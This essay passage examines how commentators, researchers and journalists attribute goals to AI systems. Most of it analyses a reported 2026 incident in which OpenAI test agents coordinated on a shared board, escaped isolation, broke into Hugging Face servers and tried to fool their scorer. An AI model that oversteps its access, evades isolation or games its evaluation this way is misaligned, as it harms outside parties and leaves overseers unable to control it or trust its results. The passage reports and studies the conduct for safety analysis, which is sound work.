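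For goals and intentions, the labels are a bigger problem than the type of probe. Everyone can agree on where a wall is, but to train a probe for deception, someone must first sort examples into honest and deceptive, which is the judgement the probe was supposed to make. If a researcher labels an actor playing a secret service agent "deceptive", the probe may learn to recognise acting. Two research teams that label roleplay differently could each build a detector that is accurate by their own standards, yet disagree about the same conversation. Smith and colleagues add that there may be no uniform internal state for a probe to find. A chess program may play a certain kind of attack so regularly that opponents can plan for it, even though each instance comes from a separate search and no part of the program represents the attack.

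Looking inside a model still depends on assumptions, now in the choice of labels and probe, as Rajcic and Søgaard also argue. But it gives observers something new to predict. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) examines whether researchers can adjust a very small model's activations so that it chooses STOP instead of KEEP in invented shutdown scenarios, without changing its answers on other tasks. It explicitly does not treat a KEEP as proof of a motive. Such an adjustment tests an attribution when two explanations predict different effects from it. In the hospital that Bellot and colleagues imagined, the system's past prescriptions fit two beliefs about the drug equally well. If a probe indicated one of them, and changing only that part of the activations switched the prescriptions for patients on the second drug, an observer would have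 a reason to expect a particular treatment, which past prescriptions alone could not provide.

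## Public disputes in 2026 over what AI systems meant and wanted

Researchers who probe or steer a model can choose their question in advance and repeat the test. Journalists, lawyers and columnists usually have to interpret an AI system's actions afterwards, often from text the system produced. When the chatbot Grok apologised in January 2026, reporters were wrong about who was speaking. After a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July, most commentators agreed on the basic facts but argued over how to describe them.

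### An apology on request

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and underage girls. After a user asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", it posted on X expressing deep regret, blaming a failure in safeguards and saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. Several news outlets reported that xAI was finally dealing with the problem. Newsweek's headline said that Grok had apologised, and The Guardian reported that xAI said it was improving its systems. Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that xAI had issued no such statement. When Reuters asked the company for comment, it sent the same reply it sent to almost everyone, "legacy media lies".

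Readers could take the post as a statement by xAI or as Grok's answer to one user's request. The difference matters because the post contained a promise. If xAI was speaking, readers could expect its engineers to review the safeguards. If Grok was only doing what the user asked, a different request should have produced a different statement, which a reporter could have checked by asking Grok for a defiant refusal to apologise.

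The number of outlets that carried the story made it look better supported than it was. Ball thinks that Reuters mistook the post for a company statement and that the others adapted its report, which Reuters later amended. If so, the other outlets' reports added no evidence to Reuters's own.

Ball blames the habit of treating chatbots as people. That explanation fits Newsweek's headline better than The Guardian's line, which attributed a machine's words to a company and nothing human to the machine. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that she searches her drafts for places where she has used "AI" as a noun, and that she writes that models "generate output" rather than say things. An editor who did the same could still have approved "xAI says".

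Lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage also relied on a chatbot's statements about itself when they accused Google of training its model Gemini on copyrighted books. Their complaint quotes Gemini as confirming that it had learned from N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. Ball points out that Gemini cannot check this because it has no access to its training data. Gemini had just quoted from the novel in the same conversation, which was better evidence.

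### Three accounts of one breach

The July case was much more complicated. OpenAI was using agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

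In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests. It attributes much of the behaviour to persistence and to reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's observation that the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some took greater risks as they reasoned more about a task.

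OpenAI also let in two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their tests worked, and less to steal answers. This explanation is more specific than OpenAI's. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they wanted a passing score rather than a solution.

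The investigators had an AI model tag the reasons given by each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To reach the scorer or learn about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
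| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To get the target of their test reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These figures may be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did the tagging, and it had also powered about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they didn't have time to check its tags in detail. Nobody has published a second, independent coding of the same transcripts, which would be needed to measure agreement between coders with a kappa.

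The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then retold the story in an essay, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he described three successive civilizations of agents and compared two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson objects to his writing that agents "felt" frustration, joined a "conspiracy" and "sacrificed" themselves, and to his calling the end of an agent's run a death.

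Rao, in *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, describes a dispute whose views ranged from the birth of a machine civilization to an ordinary security failure with badly isolated software. But many of the disputants described the agents as acting with a purpose. OpenAI's dry report describes them as acting "in pursuit of their goal" of solving the tests. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer, insisted in Mint that the agents "were never a civilization", but he too wrote that they acted in service of a goal. Olson rejects the word "wanted", yet she writes in her opening sentence that the agents "deceived their human overseers", which is a stronger claim than the investigators make. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about tampering with their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and agents very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

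### Goals and feelings

Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as giving human traits, such as intent, emotion and desire, to something that isn't human. The definition covers both intent and emotion, which raise different questions. An observer can test whether an agent is aiming at a passing score by changing what would earn one, but no comparable test shows whether the agent feels frustrated when it fails.

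Much of the dispute came from treating these as the same. Olson argues that AI systems have no wants because they consist of computer code and are not sentient. But intentions in List's sense do not require consciousness, so her conclusion needs a further argument. Goedecke (2026) makes this point in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, where he notes that one can say the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king without thinking that it is anxious.

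Patel's defence has the opposite weakness. In an addendum, he said he saw no value in refusing to speak of "intention, motivation, and collaboration" when the agents' behaviour is "impossible" (in Gizmodo's quotation) or "difficult" (in Olson's) to make sense of without them. None of these three words names a feeling, so someone could accept the whole addendum and still object to "felt" or to "giddy with excitement", another phrase from the essay.

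Patel could reply that the agents used emotional language themselves. As Olson quotes Patel's essay, one agent wrote, "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice." Wijk and colleagues print a longer version of what appears to be the same passage, in which the agent's gut feeling is against throwing away its remaining budget. It goes ahead anyway because of "continuity and fairness" and a calculation of the total benefit. The shortened quotation therefore makes the decision sound emotional, when in the longer version the agent decided against its gut feeling.

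An AI agent's emotional language is weak evidence that it feels anything, because language models learn from text in which people constantly describe their feelings. The investigators mostly avoided this problem by writing that agents "expressed" excitement, a claim readers can check against the transcript. Gizmodo reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks AI will never be conscious, worries that people who read about agents with human qualities may conclude that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights.

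Most of the agents on the board joined the attack, but one called it malicious and stayed out. In a LessWrong comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a reader asked for this agent's name so that people could honour and remember it. The reader was treating a single run as the agent. If the agent is the set of weights, then the agent that refused probably also carried out most of the attack.

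### Who gets the blame

Seth also worried, as many critics did, that this language draws attention away from OpenAI. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that the model "did not want to escape" and told people to "follow the money". In his view, researchers are racing to build better models, so security gets in the way of what their employers want most. Olson thinks words such as "rogue" make it easy to forget OpenAI's failures.

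OpenAI's report contains much evidence of those failures. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI paused some tests in early July after an outage and resumed them on 7 July, four days before the main attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

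Goedecke thinks blame doesn't depend on the words used to describe AI agents. If overenthusiastic interns had broken into Hugging Face, he says, nobody would need to prove that the interns were mindless before blaming OpenAI. The comparison shows that a company can be responsible for agents with goals. But the description could still affect blame, because people would also blame the interns and might therefore blame the company less. A finding of intention can also count against a company. If American federal courts extended their rule about employees' intentions to AI agents, a finding that the agents meant to break in would be worse for OpenAI than a finding that they malfunctioned.

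Researchers could test whether human language shifts blame by giving one group of readers Patel's essay and another group OpenAI's report, then asking both how much the company was at fault. The Grok case provides some evidence that the critics are right to worry. Readers who believed that Grok's apology came from xAI would have thought the company had admitted a fault and started to correct it, when it had done neither in public.

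OpenAI also influenced the discussion by helping to set the scope of the outside investigation. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, nearly all of them about the agents, such as which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or concealed anything. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37. The independent evidence therefore covered the agents' motives at length but included very little about the decisions of the people who ran the tests.

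In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, a retrospective from 25 October, Higgins (2026) rightly says that these limits leave the picture incomplete. He also goes further than most critics, denying that the agents were "cheating" or "hacking" and saying that they coordinated because they had been told to. The investigators' evidence contradicts this. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, the instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside the task's scope. His claims are right only in that some agents followed instructions from other agents.

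Catalini's explanation and the investigators' can both be true because they explain different things. Competition between companies may explain why OpenAI ran the tests again so soon after an outage, but not why the agents then attacked Hugging Face rather than some other company.

Some objections were mainly about tone. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar would have preferred something closer to an official plane crash report. A reader can share that preference and still agree with Patel about what the agents did and why.

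### Which description predicts more?

Goedecke mainly argues that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as programs that imitate text. He says the first view explains why some agents gave up their own chances for the group, why a hierarchy of planners and workers appeared, and why some agents argued or refused to cooperate.

But he drew up the list after the event, and "human-like" is broad enough to fit almost any outcome. If no agent had refused to cooperate, one could have called that human-like too, because people tend to follow the crowd. The agents also behaved in ways one would not expect of a large group of people. The investigators noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Across all the transcripts, they found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did it. If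 a thousand employees had known that a break-in was under way, at least one would probably have told someone.

Matthan offers a more specific alternative, that the agents were merely finding the shortest path through whatever stood between them and their evaluation. That does not easily explain why some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tests and could help only others. He also says the agents did not pause before doing what a person with a conscience would have balked at, but several did. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

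Either description might be better if it mentioned that the agents that took these risks often believed they had already failed their own tests, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them for having seen the answer. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one of them wrote. "Sacrifice rational." An agent that believed this would see little to lose. OpenAI's training may also explain the behavior, since a model that has learned to work with other agents may carry out a request from one of them without any loyalty to the group.

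The philosopher Raphaël Millière proposed a better way to sort the vocabulary. He accepts talk of goals when it implies something testable about what would have happened in other circumstances, and objects to metaphors that don't. His example of a testable claim is that the agents would have stopped if they had known the truth about the grader. "Civilization" doesn't yield a comparable prediction, and one would not expect a civilization to collapse the way this activity did. Many runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them.

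### Would the truth have stopped them?

The published evidence substantially supports Millière's claim. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tests. They held these answers back because they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If an agent had submitted its answer on 9 July, it would have passed and its run would have ended, two days before the main attack.

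Some agents also changed their plans when they saw less to gain. One planned a risky experiment on the scorer but dropped it after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's own test. Another, which coordinated hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the tests. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

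Other evidence suggests that some agents would have continued even if they had known their answers would pass. According to the same unchecked analysis, only about 60 of the 100 agents in the table acted mainly to get information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. An agent that was exploring or carrying out an assignment might have continued anyway.

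The investigators couldn't test the claim on the most important model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

This incident shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale even when their developer intends to keep them apart, but a single incident can't show how often this happens. Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern was also outside the investigators' scope. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began joined in, but this is weaker evidence than 480 independent decisions would be, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and read the same messages.

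To find out why they joined, somebody would have to change one condition and rerun the test. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, so researchers could put copies of it in a simulation that has a message board and an imitation of Hugging Face but no connection to anything real. They could then tell half the copies, truthfully, that nobody will check how they got their answers.

| If the agent mainly | What it should do once it knows |
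|---|---|
| wants to pass its own test | Submit its answer and stop |
| wants the other agents to pass too | Tell them first, then submit |
| does what other agents ask | Carry on for as long as they keep asking |
| explores whatever it can reach | Carry on |

An agent that shared the news before submitting would have nothing to gain. It might be acting altruistically or following a trained habit of reporting results. The researchers could distinguish the two by telling some agents that all the others had already passed. An agent trying to help would then have no reason to post, while one reporting out of habit would probably post anyway.
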